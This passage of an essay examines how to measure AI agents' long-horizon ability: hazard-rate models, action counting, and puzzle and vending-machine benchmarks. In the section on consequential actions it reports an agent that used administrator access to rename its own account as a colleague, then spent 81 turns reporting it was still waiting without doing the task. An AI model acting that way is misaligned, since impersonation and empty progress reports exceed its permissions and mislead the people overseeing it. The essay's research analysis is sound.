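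He was also puzzled by Claude Opus 4.5. It had a great 50% horizon but an average 80% horizon, so he had expected its k to be closer to the human value. Its estimated k was instead similar to that of other AI models, and he thought this might just be due to noisy data.

Curves that suggest a declining hazard rate can arise even when the rate stays constant during each task. If the rate did decline during a task, the hundredth action would be less risky than the tenth, which would complicate the case for counting actions. The decline might also be evidence of agency, since an agent that gets through the first hour may have understood the task and be able to fix what goes wrong later.

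### How a mixture of tasks hides the hazard rate

METR's curve compares success on short tasks with success on different, longer tasks, and doesn't record when an agent fails within a task. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) shows that we therefore can't tell from the curve whether the hazard rate rises or falls within a task.

Suppose that half of all tasks are safe, with a 0.1% chance of a fatal error at each action, and half are risky, with a 5% chance. These rates never change, however long the task is. An agent would then have the following success rates:

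| | 10-action tasks | 100-action tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Safe tasks | 99.0% | 90.5% |
| Risky tasks | 59.9% | 0.6% |
| All tasks | 79.4% | 45.5% |

An analyst who sees only the bottom row would infer a failure rate of about 2.3% per action over the first 10 actions, since 0.977^10 is about 0.79. Success then falls from 79.4% to 45.5% over the next 90 actions, a failure rate of only about 0.6% per action, so the agent would seem to have become much more reliable as it went along.

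The average risk looks lower on longer tasks because the risky tasks have dropped out of the successes. They make up about 38% of the successes on 10-action tasks but less than 1% on 100-action tasks. Ord recognised this possibility in his first paper but didn't return to it when he revised his conclusion.

Zhao proves that the problem applies to METR's curve. If the slope β is at most 1 (equivalently, if the 80% horizon is at most a quarter of the 50% horizon), some mixture of tasks with constant hazard rates will reproduce the curve exactly. Some mixtures of tasks with rising hazard rates will also reproduce it, as will some with falling hazard rates if β is below 1. More data of the same kind wouldn't distinguish these explanations, because they all predict the same curve.

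The estimate for humans has the same weakness, and METR's data also combine people of different abilities. The most able people may account for a disproportionate share of the successes on long tasks. The low human value of k could therefore partly reflect differences between people, even if nobody gets better at avoiding errors during a task.

### What repeated runs show

Running an agent several times on the same task provides some of the missing information. In the example, an agent that attempts a safe 10-action task twice succeeds both times with probability 0.999²⁰, which is also its chance of completing one safe 20-action task. For risky tasks, both probabilities are 0.95²⁰. Averaged over both kinds of task, two successes on a 10-action task and one success on a 20-action task each have a probability of 66.9%.

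If the hazard rate is constant within each task, succeeding twice at a task is as likely as succeeding once at a task twice as long, whatever the mixture of safe and risky tasks. If the hazard rate rises during a task, the equivalent single task is less than twice as long, and if it falls, more than twice as long. For example, the equivalent task is about 1.4 times as long with a Weibull k of 2 within each task, and 4 times as long with a k of 0.5.

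Zhao estimated this factor from METR's two public sets of run records, which cover 170 and 228 tasks. No AI model's 95% interval was entirely above two, so the repeated runs provide no evidence that hazard rates fall during a task. For the five leading models in the older set, including o3 and GPT-5, the whole interval was below two, which suggests that hazard rates rise.

Results on the newer set are less consistent. In the main analysis, the median factor for ten leading models was about 1.4, and the intervals for nine of them were entirely below two. But when Zhao used only tasks on which METR had timed people, none of the ten intervals was entirely below two.

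Several assumptions could also be wrong. If runs launched together tend to succeed or fail together, for instance because they share computers, hazard rates will seem to rise when they don't. Zhao partly guards against this by comparing runs from different batches. The analysis also assumes that the mix of easy and hard tasks is the same at every length, and that a short task resembles the start of a longer one. Neither assumption is obviously true of METR's collection, in which the shortest tasks are single questions and the longest are research problems.

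Even a reliable factor below two therefore has more than one explanation. Errors might compound as an agent works, or longer tasks might contain problems whose difficulty for AI grows faster than the time experts need. Zhao concludes that researchers would need to test the same task at several lengths to distinguish these explanations. The paper is very recent, and AI assistants did much of its mathematics and wrote its code, although Zhao reports checking the results. The basic argument about mixtures is easy to verify by hand, so it deserves more confidence than the estimates.

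Repeated runs give clearer evidence against the idea that a single error rate per action explains an agent's failures. If an agent were 99% reliable on every action, it would complete a 69-action task about half the time, and eight attempts at the task would all have the same result less than 1% of the time. Zhao cites Nguyen and Fithian's finding that 83% of the sets of repeated runs in METR's data were unanimous, compared with about 60% expected if runs were independent.

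Success therefore seems to depend a lot on what the task requires, such as a technique the model doesn't know or a web page it can't read. Each extra action may still add some risk of failure. But when two tasks take a similar number of actions, that number is a poor guide to which one an agent will fail.

### A script, a single choice and a negotiation

The number of actions might not measure agency even if it predicted failure perfectly. For example, a task might consist of running the same command 10,000 times. An agent that enters the commands one by one, with 99.99% reliability per command, has only a 37% chance of finishing without an error. The simple model therefore rates the task as very demanding, but the only planning it needs is the decision to repeat the command. In Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's comparison, it is like a maze with one very long corridor and no junctions.

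A sensible agent would write a short script to run the command 10,000 times. One could then count only two actions, writing the script and starting it. This count tracks agency better, but only because it leaves out the repeated actions. If the commands are independent, METR's rule about work that people could split up would also keep them from counting as one long task.

Conversely, a single action can achieve a complex goal. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel consider selecting the correct interest rate for a national economy far more complex than turning off a light switch, though each can end in one action. Much of the difference lies in the work before the decision. If a central banker has to decide what evidence to collect, commission forecasts and follow up surprising results, the task involves many dependent actions, and a full count would include them.

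Suppose instead that all the evidence is already in a folder and the banker only has to read it and name a rate. The task now takes few actions, but the decision may still be very difficult. It requires mostly judgment and very little adjusting to events, which is part of agency. The low action count would therefore be a fair guide to how much agency the task requires, but a bad guide to its difficulty or importance.

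A long negotiation is the example that best supports Rein's intuition. A trade negotiator might exchange 40 messages over several weeks, and each reply changes what they should offer next. The commenter who wrote about containing the number of possible plans thought that persuading a person had the right kind of difficulty. The persuader has to try different approaches, learn from the responses and keep revising their idea of what the other person is thinking.

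But a better negotiator might reach the same agreement in ten messages. Evaluators who counted messages would credit the less skilful negotiator with more agency. One of Lassiter and Bent's measures avoids this by dividing the minimum number of actions needed by the number the agent takes. If ten was the minimum, the better negotiator would score 1 and the other would score 0.25. In a negotiation, though, the minimum depends on how the other side behaves, so nobody can work it out from the instructions.

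Counting only decisions that depend on the results of earlier ones would handle these cases better. The script needs one or two such decisions, while the negotiation may need dozens. This count is also closer to how Chan and colleagues describe long-term planning, but it leaves out some things that make goals complex. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel mention a drone that must search as much ground as possible while saving energy and avoiding hazards. Balancing these aims can make each decision harder without adding more decisions.

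### Newton, Watt and ordinary competence

*The "Length" of "Horizons"* complains that a time horizon doesn't describe what was unusual about Newton or Watt. The same complaint applies to action counts. In 1765 Watt thought of the separate condenser, which made steam engines much more efficient, and his first commercial engines started work in 1776. A count of actions would reflect some of the work in those eleven years but almost nothing of what was special about the idea.

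A commenter replied that AI systems may have different limits from people. The essay's author agreed that a measure of AI agency doesn't have to apply to humans, but still thought comparing AI with humans was a useful check.

It is a useful check on whether a measure captures everything we mean by agency, but less useful for deciding whether the measure can distinguish between AI models. Most adults can get through a day of errands with dozens of dependent steps, so this ability doesn't vary enough among them to explain why Newton was exceptional. It may vary a great deal among AI models. A good count of dependent decisions could therefore show which models can be trusted with a day of errands. But a model that matched people on this count would have shown only ordinary competence, which isn't evidence that it could have invented the condenser.

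## Why actions are hard to count consistently

Suppose a programmer has to rename a function that appears once in each of 40 files. If she opens, edits and saves each file by hand, she might press 60 keys per file, which makes 2,400 keystrokes or 40 edits. She could instead use three commands: one to list the files that contain the name, one to replace it in all of them and one to run the tests. She could also save those commands as a script and run it as a single action. The action count for this task is therefore 2,400, 40, 3 or 1, depending on her method and on what counts as an action.

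This range comes from two choices, the unit to count and the method to use. The programmer does the same thing whether an evaluator counts edits or keystrokes, so that choice changes only the unit. Using commands instead of editing by hand changes the method as well. An evaluator has to settle both to compare tasks by their action counts.

### Keystrokes, edits and tool calls

The unit would hardly matter if changing it multiplied every count by the same number, as switching from hours to minutes does. But a change of unit can reverse the ranking of two tasks. Here is the rename, done by hand, next to the job of typing out a new 150-line file (the figures are invented):

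| | Renaming the function | Writing the new file |
|---|---|---|
| Keystrokes | 2,400 | 6,000 |
| Files edited | 40 | 1 |

Writing the file is two and a half times as long in keystrokes, while the rename is 40 times as long in files edited.

Benchmark designers determine what counts as one action when they decide which actions an agent may take, so 20 actions in one benchmark aren't equivalent to 20 in another. In the survey by Hartmann and Koller, actions range from single mouse clicks to whole Python programs. ALFWorld is a text version of ALFRED, a set of household tasks in a simulated 3D kitchen. In ALFWorld, "go to shelf 6" is one action, but in ALFRED an agent reaches the shelf through a series of moves and turns. In AppWorld, a benchmark of everyday phone and computer tasks, agents act by writing Python, so one action can contain a loop that sends a hundred emails.

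The unit also matters for real renaming tasks. Yin and Feng (2026), in *Do AI Agents Know When a Task Is Simple?*, used a small open-source Python library and gave agents six tools for actions such as searching, reading a file and editing it. They first ran known correct solutions through the tools. Renaming one of the library's decoder classes and renaming one of its encoder classes each took six tool calls. But the decoder rename required 9,975 tokens (the chunks of text that a language model reads and writes) and the encoder rename only 2,712, because one of the decoder's files is very large.

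Yin and Feng then had GPT-4o attempt each rename three times, with instructions to be thorough. It read slightly more files for the encoder than for the decoder (2.3 versus 2.0 on average) but used far fewer tokens (about 35,000 versus 100,000). Which rename is longer again depends on the unit. The difference in files may be chance, since it amounts to one extra file over three runs, but the difference in tokens is much too large to be chance.

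### Actions taken, reference solutions and the fewest that would do

After defining what counts as one action, an evaluator can still count the actions an agent took in a particular run, the actions in a reference solution, or the fewest actions that would complete the task.

Actions taken are the easiest to count, because the software that runs an agent usually logs them, but they include the agent's mistakes. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the horizon a task requires from the horizon a run realises, and gives a hypothetical example in which repeated failures turn a twenty-operation task into eighty. Its study of 95 failed runs shows how much of a log can follow an error. In the median run, the error entered 18% of the way through, and the gap between the error and its visible result took up 67% of the run. An AI model annotated the runs,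 so these percentages are rough.

Those runs also show how much the count depends on the agent system. Most came from a public collection of failed runs on questions from two benchmarks, GAIA and AssistantBench. The median run there had 32.5 steps for Magentic-One, a team of cooperating agents, and 10 for teams built with another system, CaptainAgent. Each message counts as a step, so some of the gap probably comes from how the systems divide work into messages rather than from the questions.

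Counting only successful runs removes some of the errors but leaves the wasted effort. Yin and Feng also compared simulated agents that followed fixed rules on 121 small code edits. Three agents completed every task, averaging 6.6, 7.6 and 15.9 tool calls. The agent with the highest average read every file in the project before changing anything. It made nearly the same number of calls on every task, so judged by its call count, a one-line edit would look almost as long as a change to the whole project. A fourth agent had the lowest average, 5.7 calls, but failed a third of the tasks because it never looked for the less obvious places that needed changing. A low count can therefore mean that the agent was efficient or that it missed part of the work.

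Using a reference solution avoids these problems, since every agent faces the same number. But that number reflects the method of whoever wrote the solution. Lassiter and Bent list a "granularity score" that compares an agent's steps with the reference:

GS = 1 − |agent steps − reference steps| / max(agent steps, reference steps)

If the reference for the rename has 40 edits and an agent runs one script instead, the score is 1 − 39/40, or 0.025, which is below the proposed pass mark of 0.75. An agent that edited all 40 files by hand would get a perfect score.

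Another measure in Hartmann and Koller's survey, plan adherence, compares the agent's actions with a reference plan position by position. If the plan is search, open, edit, test, submit, an agent that lists the files first and then follows the plan exactly does every step one position late. None of its first five actions match, so its adherence is zero. They call comparison with a reference sequence conservative, because it assumes one correct sequence when most tasks have several.

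### Why the minimum is usually unknown

The smallest number of actions that can complete a task seems the best count of what the task requires, since it leaves out both the agent's errors and the reference author's habits. In some settings, evaluators can calculate it. A researcher testing a robot's navigation can use a map to find the shortest route. Lassiter and Bent describe a standard navigation score for successful runs, which is the shortest distance divided by the distance travelled. A robot that travels 25 metres when the shortest route is 10 metres scores 0.4. For block-stacking puzzles, where the designer specifies every rule, a search program can look for the shortest plan.

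Yin and Feng define the minimum more generally. The best sequence of actions π* for a task τ is the cheapest one that is reliable enough:

π* = argmin C(π), subject to P(success | π, τ) ≥ 1 − ε

Here ε is the risk of failure that the evaluator accepts, and C is a weighted sum of time, tokens, tool calls and files read. If only tool calls have a nonzero weight, the measure becomes the fewest tool calls.

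Measuring a minimum for the library was possible only because correct solutions already existed. Edits to one, two and three files took four, six and eight tool calls, which is two per file plus two. If that pattern continued, the rename across 40 files would need 82 calls. An agent with a command line could do it in three. The minimum therefore depends on the agent's tools, even when the instructions and the result are identical.

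The number of actions also depends on whether the count assumes hindsight. Suppose a fault entered a program in one of its last eight versions, and an engineer has to find that version and undo the change. An engineer who already knows the version needs one action, while one who doesn't can find it in three tests, by testing a version in the middle and discarding half of the candidates each time, and then undo the change with a fourth action. Yin and Feng's formula gives a minimum of one, because it is calculated over fixed sequences of actions, and the sequence that undoes the right change always succeeds. That minimum leaves out the search for the right change, which is most of the task.

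To count the actions spent finding the answer, an evaluator would have to replace the best sequence of actions with the best strategy for someone who starts without the answer. The count then depends on what else that person knows. An engineer who remembers that only two of the eight versions changed the relevant code needs one test instead of three. For open-ended work, such as finding out why customers are leaving, nobody can list all the possible strategies or prove which is shortest.

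Daniel Filan described a different kind of minimum in his AXRP interview with Rein. He recalled a paper by his former colleague Cassidy Laidlaw about when deep reinforcement learning (training a neural network by trial and error) succeeds. The method starts with an agent that acts at random and finds the best next action if all later actions stay random. It then finds the best next action if the agent follows that improved rule afterwards, and so on. Filan said the number of rounds needed predicted very well whether training would work. This count reflects how much the value of one action depends on later ones, so it may track agency more closely than a total of actions does. But it requires a simulated environment with a defined reward, which few workplace tasks can provide.

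### People and agents take different numbers of actions

METR notes that when agents complete a task, they tend to take fewer actions than people do. If an agent saves a complete 150-line program in a single tool call, and a person writes the same program in fifteen rounds of one edit and one test, the agent has taken 1 action and the person has taken 30.

Inconsistent action counts make it hard to compare the reliability of individual actions across agents. If every action carries the same risk of a fatal error, an agent that takes 70 actions per task and completes half of its runs gets each action right about 99% of the time. An agent that completes the same tasks equally often in 7 larger actions gets each one right about 91% of the time, so it looks much less reliable per action despite having the same success rate.

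A scale based on agents' own actions would also shift as models improve. If a new model needs 5 actions where its predecessor needed 30, the tasks will appear shorter, and the new model's horizon measured in actions could fall even though it can do more. Counting a person's actions would keep the scale fixed, but someone would have to record people at work and divide what they did into actions.

Rein told AXRP in 2025 that agents took "something like 10 to 50 actions" on METR's longer tasks, which take people hours. That is surprisingly few, but the agents did a great deal of reasoning before each action. METR then limited each run to about 8 million tokens. An agent that used them all over 50 actions would process an average of 160,000 tokens per action, though much of this would probably be earlier text it was rereading. In many of METR's setups, the model also proposed several actions,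 reviewed them and selected one. A log of the actions carried out omits the rejected proposals, although comparing them was part of the decision.

Whether reasoning counts as an action is a matter of convention, and Yin and Feng use both conventions. Their simulation lists "reason" as an action, alongside search and edit. In their experiments with GPT-4o, reasoning is not one of the tools, so it adds tokens but no tool calls.

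Leaving reasoning out of the count gives odd results. One agent might try twenty configurations of a program and look at the result of each, while another reasons through all twenty without running them and enters only the best one. Both considered the same options, but the first is counted as taking 20 actions and the second as taking 1. A long mathematical proof would also count as a single action if the model wrote it down only after finishing it.

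Including reasoning doesn't solve the problem, because thought has no obvious unit. An evaluator would again get different rankings depending on whether they counted tokens, sentences or changes of approach. They also couldn't make the same count for people, whose reasoning leaves no log. Measuring how long an expert takes avoids this difficulty, because that time includes thinking.

### Step counts in benchmarks

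Despite these problems, many benchmark designers have used step counts to label tasks as easy or hard. Hartmann and Koller report that the most common objective indicator of difficulty is the length of a "gold trajectory", meaning the minimum number of actions needed to reach the goal. They cite two studies in which this length affected agents' performance, one of AppWorld and one of planning puzzles such as block stacking. In such puzzles, though, a longer solution usually comes with more objects to move and more possible actions at each point, which Hartmann and Koller also list as indicators of difficulty, so the effect may not come from length alone.

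GAIA sorts its questions into three levels, based loosely on how many steps and how many different tools an answer requires. This is a reasonable way to label questions, but the levels are poor evidence about how step count alone affects performance. If agents do worse at a higher level, the cause may be the longer sequence, the need to combine more tools, or one particular tool that the easier questions don't require.

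Some benchmarks for web and phone agents, such as Mind2Web and AITW, use recorded action sequences to score the agent rather than to rate the task. They compare each of the agent's actions with what a person did at that point. Someone booking a flight can enter the date before or after the destination, but a step-by-step comparison accepts only the recorded order. The benchmark m&m's instead compares the sets of actions, ignoring their order. Both methods measure agreement with a reference, so an agent could score highly and still fail the task by getting one essential action wrong.

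Lassiter and Bent include a scale for testing whether an agent keeps track of earlier information. They call tasks of two or three steps short-range, four to seven middle-range and eight or more long-range. Their proposed pass marks fall from 95% correct use of earlier information on short-range tasks to 70% on long-range ones. These are targets and don't show how agents perform. A task's range depends on what counts as a step, since sending one email could take two steps ("find the address" and "send the message") or more than eight if each click counts.

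The survey also describes plan length as the ratio of the estimated number of steps an AI system needs to the number a person would take for a similar task. This is better than a bare total because the unit cancels if both counts use the same one. But agents tend to take fewer actions than people, so a low ratio could mean that the agent plans well or just that it types in larger blocks. Lassiter and Bent don't report success rates for tasks grouped by this ratio, so they give no evidence that it predicts which tasks agents complete.

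### Counting only what changes the outside world

Wang and colleagues describe a run that suggests another way to count. An agent in a simulated software company had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find a code repository, then copy the repository and start a server. The agent, which was logged into the company chat as an administrator, renamed its own account "Alex Turner" and sent the question to a different colleague. It spent the remaining 81 turns reporting that it was still waiting for an answer. When the run ended after 22 minutes, the agent had not copied the repository.

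The log contains 201 events, including 98 actions by the agent. Only two of these actions changed anything outside the agent: renaming the account and sending a message to the wrong person. Wang and colleagues argue that only these two matter. Counting only consequential actions excludes the long wait, which made the run look like substantial work. It also identifies what someone would have to repair, since restarting the agent from an earlier point would leave the account with the wrong name.

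This count is a poor measure of the task, though, because both changes were mistakes and don't reflect what the task required. The run achieved nothing, yet by this count it is two-thirds as long as a bare successful run, in which a competent agent would have made three changes by sending one message, copying the repository and starting the server.

The count also leaves out work that only gathers information. Hartmann and Koller separate tasks that change something, such as editing an image, from tasks that answer a question. An agent answering a GAIA question may search the web, read several documents and do some arithmetic, but it changes nothing until it submits the answer. Each question would therefore have a length of one, no matter how many decisions the agent made.

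When a task changes something, the evaluator still has to decide what counts as one change. The rename makes 40 changes if each file counts separately and one if the programmer submits them together. Counting consequential actions seems less useful for ranking tasks by length than for supervising agents, where the aim is to decide which actions need approval or might have to be undone.

### METR's attempts, and the comparison with expert time

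Rein told AXRP that the "intrinsic number of actions" in a task appealed to him and to others he had talked to. It would fit well with the idea that an agent runs a small risk of failure at every step. But METR had found the number tricky to measure, and Rein said that good insights had been difficult to extract from the analysis it had done. He had become more pessimistic about the approach, though he would be excited if it worked and saw "a decent chance" that he would try again. His best guess was that METR would keep using expert time, adjusted for other features of a task.

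He didn't explain how METR had counted actions or what it had compared the counts with, so this is weak evidence that no such measure could work. But METR had thousands of recorded runs and a reason to want the measure, and it had not found a convincing version by September 2025.

Expert time has some of the same faults. It depends on who does the task (the contractors took many times as long as the maintainers) and on the method. Renaming the function by hand might take 40 minutes, while writing the commands takes two. Time for the rename therefore varies by a factor of 20, while the action count varies by a factor of 2,400. Evaluators also agree on what a minute is, and minutes include reading and thinking without a separate rule for counting them.

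Action counts are better for comparing agents that attempt the same task with the same tools. The logs are exact, take almost no effort to collect and don't depend on how fast the computers were running. If evaluators decide that the unit was wrong, they can often recount from the same logs, whereas a badly timed human attempt has to be repeated.

Counting actions from agent logs saves the most money on long tasks, because timing people on them is so expensive. But if no agent completes a task, the logs contain only failed attempts, which don't show how many actions the task requires. A person then has to do the task to provide a reference count, and timing that person adds almost nothing to the cost.

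## Long tasks with easy steps and short tasks with hard ones

Counting actions is mostly straightforward in a puzzle with fixed rules, because everyone agrees on what a move is and a search program can often find the fewest moves that solve the puzzle. This makes puzzles useful for testing whether tasks that need more actions are harder. When different puzzles are compared, the one that needs more moves is often not the harder one, because a solver has to find a solution as well as carry it out, and the number of moves measures only the carrying out.

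### Finding a solution and carrying it out

The Tower of Hanoi has three pegs and a stack of N disks of different sizes on the first peg. The player has to move the whole stack to the third peg, moving one disk at a time and never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. Before the largest disk can move to the third peg, the other N − 1 disks have to go to the middle peg, and afterwards they have to move on top of it. Each extra disk therefore doubles the minimum number of moves and adds one. The minimum is 2^N − 1, which is 7 moves for three disks, 255 for eight and 1,023 for ten.

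A player who knows the method can solve the Tower of Hanoi without searching. On every odd-numbered move, the player moves the smallest disk to the next peg in a fixed cycle. On every even-numbered move, the player makes the only legal move that doesn't involve the smallest disk. Ten disks still take about 17 minutes at one move per second.

River-crossing puzzles are short tasks with hard steps. In the version that AI researchers have used, N actors and their N agents have to cross a river in a boat that holds k people, and no actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is there too. Three pairs with a boat for two need only 11 crossings, but 12 of the 21 possible first boatloads break the rule immediately. The solver also has to make moves that look like setbacks, since after six crossings only two people are on the far bank, the same number as after the first.

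The river crossing has fewer positions to search than the Tower of Hanoi. Six people and a boat can be arranged on two banks in 128 ways, many of them illegal, while eight disks can be arranged on three pegs in 6,561 ways. People still tend to find the crossing harder, because they can solve the Tower of Hanoi by following a simple rule, without searching.

### Apple's puzzle experiments

In *The Illusion of Thinking* (June 2025), Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple gave both puzzles and two others to reasoning models, which are language models trained to write out long working before they answer. They mainly tested Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek's R1, and compared them with counterparts that answer without the working. Each model made 25 attempts at each puzzle size, usually with up to 64,000 tokens per attempt. It had to list every move without running code, and a simulator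 checked the list. The solution didn't have to be the shortest, but one illegal move made the attempt a failure.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet with reasoning almost always solved the five-disk Tower of Hanoi, which takes 31 moves, but it failed the river crossing puzzle with three pairs, which takes 11. Its first mistake often came around move 100 in the ten-disk Tower of Hanoi, but as early as move 4 in the river crossing.

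Within each puzzle, accuracy fell as the number of moves rose. On the Tower of Hanoi, the reasoning models' accuracy began to fall sharply at seven or eight disks, and R1 solved eight disks in only 18.2% of its attempts. This pattern did not hold across different puzzles. The models solved more than half of the Tower of Hanoi puzzles that needed about 100 moves, but consistently failed river crossings that needed about 10.

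Shojaee and colleagues suspect that the models had seen few of the larger river-crossing puzzles in their training data. This explanation is hard to separate from the difference between finding a solution and executing it, because a model that has already seen a solution doesn't have to find one.

Shojaee and colleagues also put a solution algorithm in the prompt for the Tower of Hanoi and for a puzzle about swapping two rows of checkers. The models still collapsed at about the same puzzle sizes, which the researchers took as a sign that reasoning models are bad at following logical steps. The Tower of Hanoi result is what one would expect if the models already knew the rule and were making mistakes in applying it. The checkers result is weaker evidence, because that algorithm only described how to try moves and backtrack, so a model that followed it still had to search.

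### Output limits and impossible crossings

The most damaging criticism came within days, when Lawsen (2025) pointed out in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* that six or more pairs can't cross in a boat that holds three. The experiment had therefore scored models as failing puzzles that have no solution.

Lawsen also argued that the Tower of Hanoi results reflected limits on output length. At about 10 tokens per move, a list of moves for 13 disks needs about 82,000 tokens, more than the models were allowed. Some models stopped early and wrote that the full list would be too long. When Lawsen instead asked for a program that prints the solution for 15 disks, several models wrote a correct one in under 5,000 tokens, although he ran only a few trials. This is good evidence that the models had learned the rule. But programs for the Tower of Hanoi are a standard textbook exercise, and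 writing one doesn't show that a model could carry out all 32,767 moves itself.

In a revised version of their paper, Shojaee and colleagues dropped the river crossings with six or more pairs and the Tower of Hanoi puzzles with more than 12 disks. Their main results don't depend on these puzzles, since the models were already failing with three pairs and eight disks. Lawsen had noticed that the collapse came well before the output limit, and thought the models were choosing to stop. But choosing to stop can't explain an illegal move a tenth of the way through a solution.

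Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, tested the output explanation by asking Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at a time. Each request started from the position the last one had reached, so no answer had to be long. The model still began to fail at around eight disks. Two copies of the model taking turns struggled from four disks, often making legal moves back and forth that brought them no closer to the goal.

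Adding disks changes the puzzle as well as lengthening it. *A model of errors in transformers* (2026) avoids this by always using ten disks and varying only how many of the first moves the model has to write. It also shuffles the disks' labels so that a memorised list won't work. Accuracy again collapsed as the number of moves grew, and the results fitted a formula for small random errors that accumulate. This fit supports the view that the models were failing at execution, though it doesn't rule out other explanations.

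### One puzzle with three boats

Dellibarda Varela and colleagues also gave Gemini 2.5 Pro river crossings that do have solutions, with ten attempts at each. Their results separate length from difficulty better than Apple's, because the rules stay the same and only the boat and the number of pairs change:

| Pairs | Boat holds | Crossings in a simple solution | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 3 | 2 | 11 for three pairs | Little difficulty |
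| 5 | 3 | 11 | Lowest success rate |
| 100 | 4 | 197 | Solved reliably |

With a boat for four, the solver doesn't need to search. One pair can stay in the boat and ferry the other 99 pairs across one at a time, which takes 99 trips out and 98 back. No actor is separated from their own agent, so no crossing breaks the safety rule. With five pairs and a boat for three, no such routine works, and the solver has to find one of the few safe sequences.

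The first row fits the familiarity explanation. The puzzle with three pairs and a boat for two is centuries old, and its solution probably appears many times in models' training data. But Claude 3.7 Sonnet failed it in Apple's experiment, so familiarity can't be the full explanation.

Apple's contrast still shows that a puzzle that takes more moves isn't necessarily harder for a model than a different puzzle that takes fewer. The results for larger river crossings aren't valid, and the collapse in performance on the Tower of Hanoi is doubtful evidence that models can't reason.

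Newer models seem to show the same pattern. Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026), in *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, tested six models on nine puzzles, including the Tower of Hanoi and river crossing. The models ranged from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro Preview. Accuracy was high on small puzzles but dropped abruptly, often by more than half, at a size that varied by puzzle. Longer reasoning didn't reliably help, and doing better on one kind of puzzle didn't carry over to others. These findings describe the whole group, so they don't show how far the strongest models got.

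Utsho and colleagues treat an abrupt drop in accuracy as a sign that a model relies on pattern matching, because they expect genuine reasoning to get worse gradually. The Tower of Hanoi is a poor test of this because the number of moves roughly doubles with each added disk, so accuracy can drop abruptly without any change in the model's reasoning. A model with a 99.5% chance of getting each move right would solve six disks 73% of the time, eight disks 28% of the time and ten disks less than 1% of the time.

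### Carrying out a ready-made plan

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, designed a task that gives the model all the knowledge it needs and a plan to follow. The knowledge is in a dictionary that pairs common five-letter words with whole numbers from −99 to 99. The plan is a list of words, given one or more per turn, whose numbers the model must look up and add to a running total. If "apple" is 45 and "chair" is −12, the total should be 45 after "apple" and 33 after "chair".

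In the first experiment, the models received one word per turn and had to answer without any written reasoning. All but the smallest got the first turn right almost every time. But even the best, the 32-billion-parameter version of Alibaba's Qwen3, had a less than 50% chance of getting through 15 turns without a mistake, which corresponds to an average accuracy of about 95% per turn. Larger models lasted for many more turns than smaller ones, even when both were nearly perfect on the first, so the advantage of size wasn't just extra knowledge.

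Accuracy on individual turns also fell as the task went on. This could happen because the conversation was getting longer or because it contained more of the model's own mistakes. To find out which, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the earlier answers so that a chosen share were wrong, then measured accuracy on turn 100. They counted a turn as correct if the model added the right number to its previous total, even if that total was wrong.

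Both explanations were partly right. When all the earlier answers were correct, the smaller models were still less accurate on turn 100 than at the start, but models with more than 200 billion parameters were almost perfect. When more of the earlier answers were wrong, accuracy fell further, even for the largest models. Sinha and colleagues call this self-conditioning. They suggest it happens because language models learn to produce likely continuations, and after many wrong answers another wrong answer is a likely continuation.

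In the terms of Ord's half-life model, the hazard rate rises during this task. METR's data couldn't show whether this happens in general, because its short and long tasks are different tasks. Here the steps are identical, so a change in accuracy can't be due to later steps being harder.

Reasoning made a large difference. Qwen3 models that reasoned before answering were equally accurate on turn 100 whether their earlier answers were all right or all wrong. Sinha and colleagues read some of this reasoning and found that the models didn't refer to their earlier answers. Hiding the older turns helped models that didn't reason, but this works only because each step needs only the latest total. Telling models to check their own work had mixed results, partly because they made new mistakes while checking.

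Sinha and colleagues then put all the words into a single turn and looked for the longest list that each model could add up correctly at least 80% of the time:

| Model | Longest list |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, without reasoning | 6 words or fewer |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 words |
| Grok 4 | 384 words |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 432 words |
| GPT-5 | 2,176 words |

If GPT-5's errors were independent and equally likely at every step, it made about one error per 10,000 steps. It was far ahead of the other models on a task that most schoolchildren understand, and a test of hard questions could easily fail to show such a gap.

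METR wouldn't count this sum as a long task, since several people could each add up part of the list. A model might likewise do some of the additions in parallel, so Sinha and colleagues repeated the test with chains of matrix multiplications, which are harder to split up. The models couldn't reliably multiply even two matrices without reasoning, but again managed much longer chains with it.

Unlike the running-total task, real work also gives an agent chances to notice a mistake and choose another route. Sinha and colleagues looked for self-conditioning in annotated failures from three more realistic benchmarks. They judged that about 20% of the failures on GAIA, 33% on the online shopping benchmark WebShop and 48% on ALFWorld resembled it. They caution that deciding which steps count as correct on these tasks is subjective.

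Execution has parts that can fail separately. In the Tower of Hanoi, a model can choose the wrong disk, or choose the right one and then lose track of where the disks are. *LEAD* (2026) gives models the best strategy for the Tower of Hanoi and the checkers puzzle and has them write down the new position after every move, so researchers can tell these two errors apart. This is a better test of execution than Apple's checkers experiment, because the strategy determines each move.

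### Running a vending machine

Vending-Bench, a benchmark that Backlund and Petersson introduced in February 2025, has an agent run a simulated vending machine business without a ready-made plan. The agent has to order stock, track deliveries and set prices. These decisions are easy on any given day, but Wang and colleagues note that a run can exceed 20 million tokens, or roughly 15 million words of English.

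Every model in the original study had runs that went badly wrong. Some misread delivery schedules or forgot orders they had placed, and others got stuck repeating themselves. When an agent mistakenly treats its stock as delivered, its later decisions will be sensible given that mistake but wrong for the actual state of the business.

Backlund and Petersson found no clear link between these breakdowns and when the model's context window (the text it can take in at once) filled up. A model can lose track of the business even when all the text fits in its window. This supports a distinction in *The Horizon Gap* between a long-horizon task, which needs many decisions, and a long context, which is a property of the model.

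The failures in that study show that easy decisions can add up to a hard task. But most of the models tested came out in 2024, so the results can't be used to judge how well current models would run the business.

### Short tasks with hard steps

METR's task of finding a collision in a modified version of MD5 is at the other extreme. MD5's output is 128 bits long, so a brute-force search for two inputs with the same output would take about 2^64 attempts, or nearly 600 years at a billion attempts per second. Published attacks on ordinary MD5 find such a pair in seconds on a home computer.

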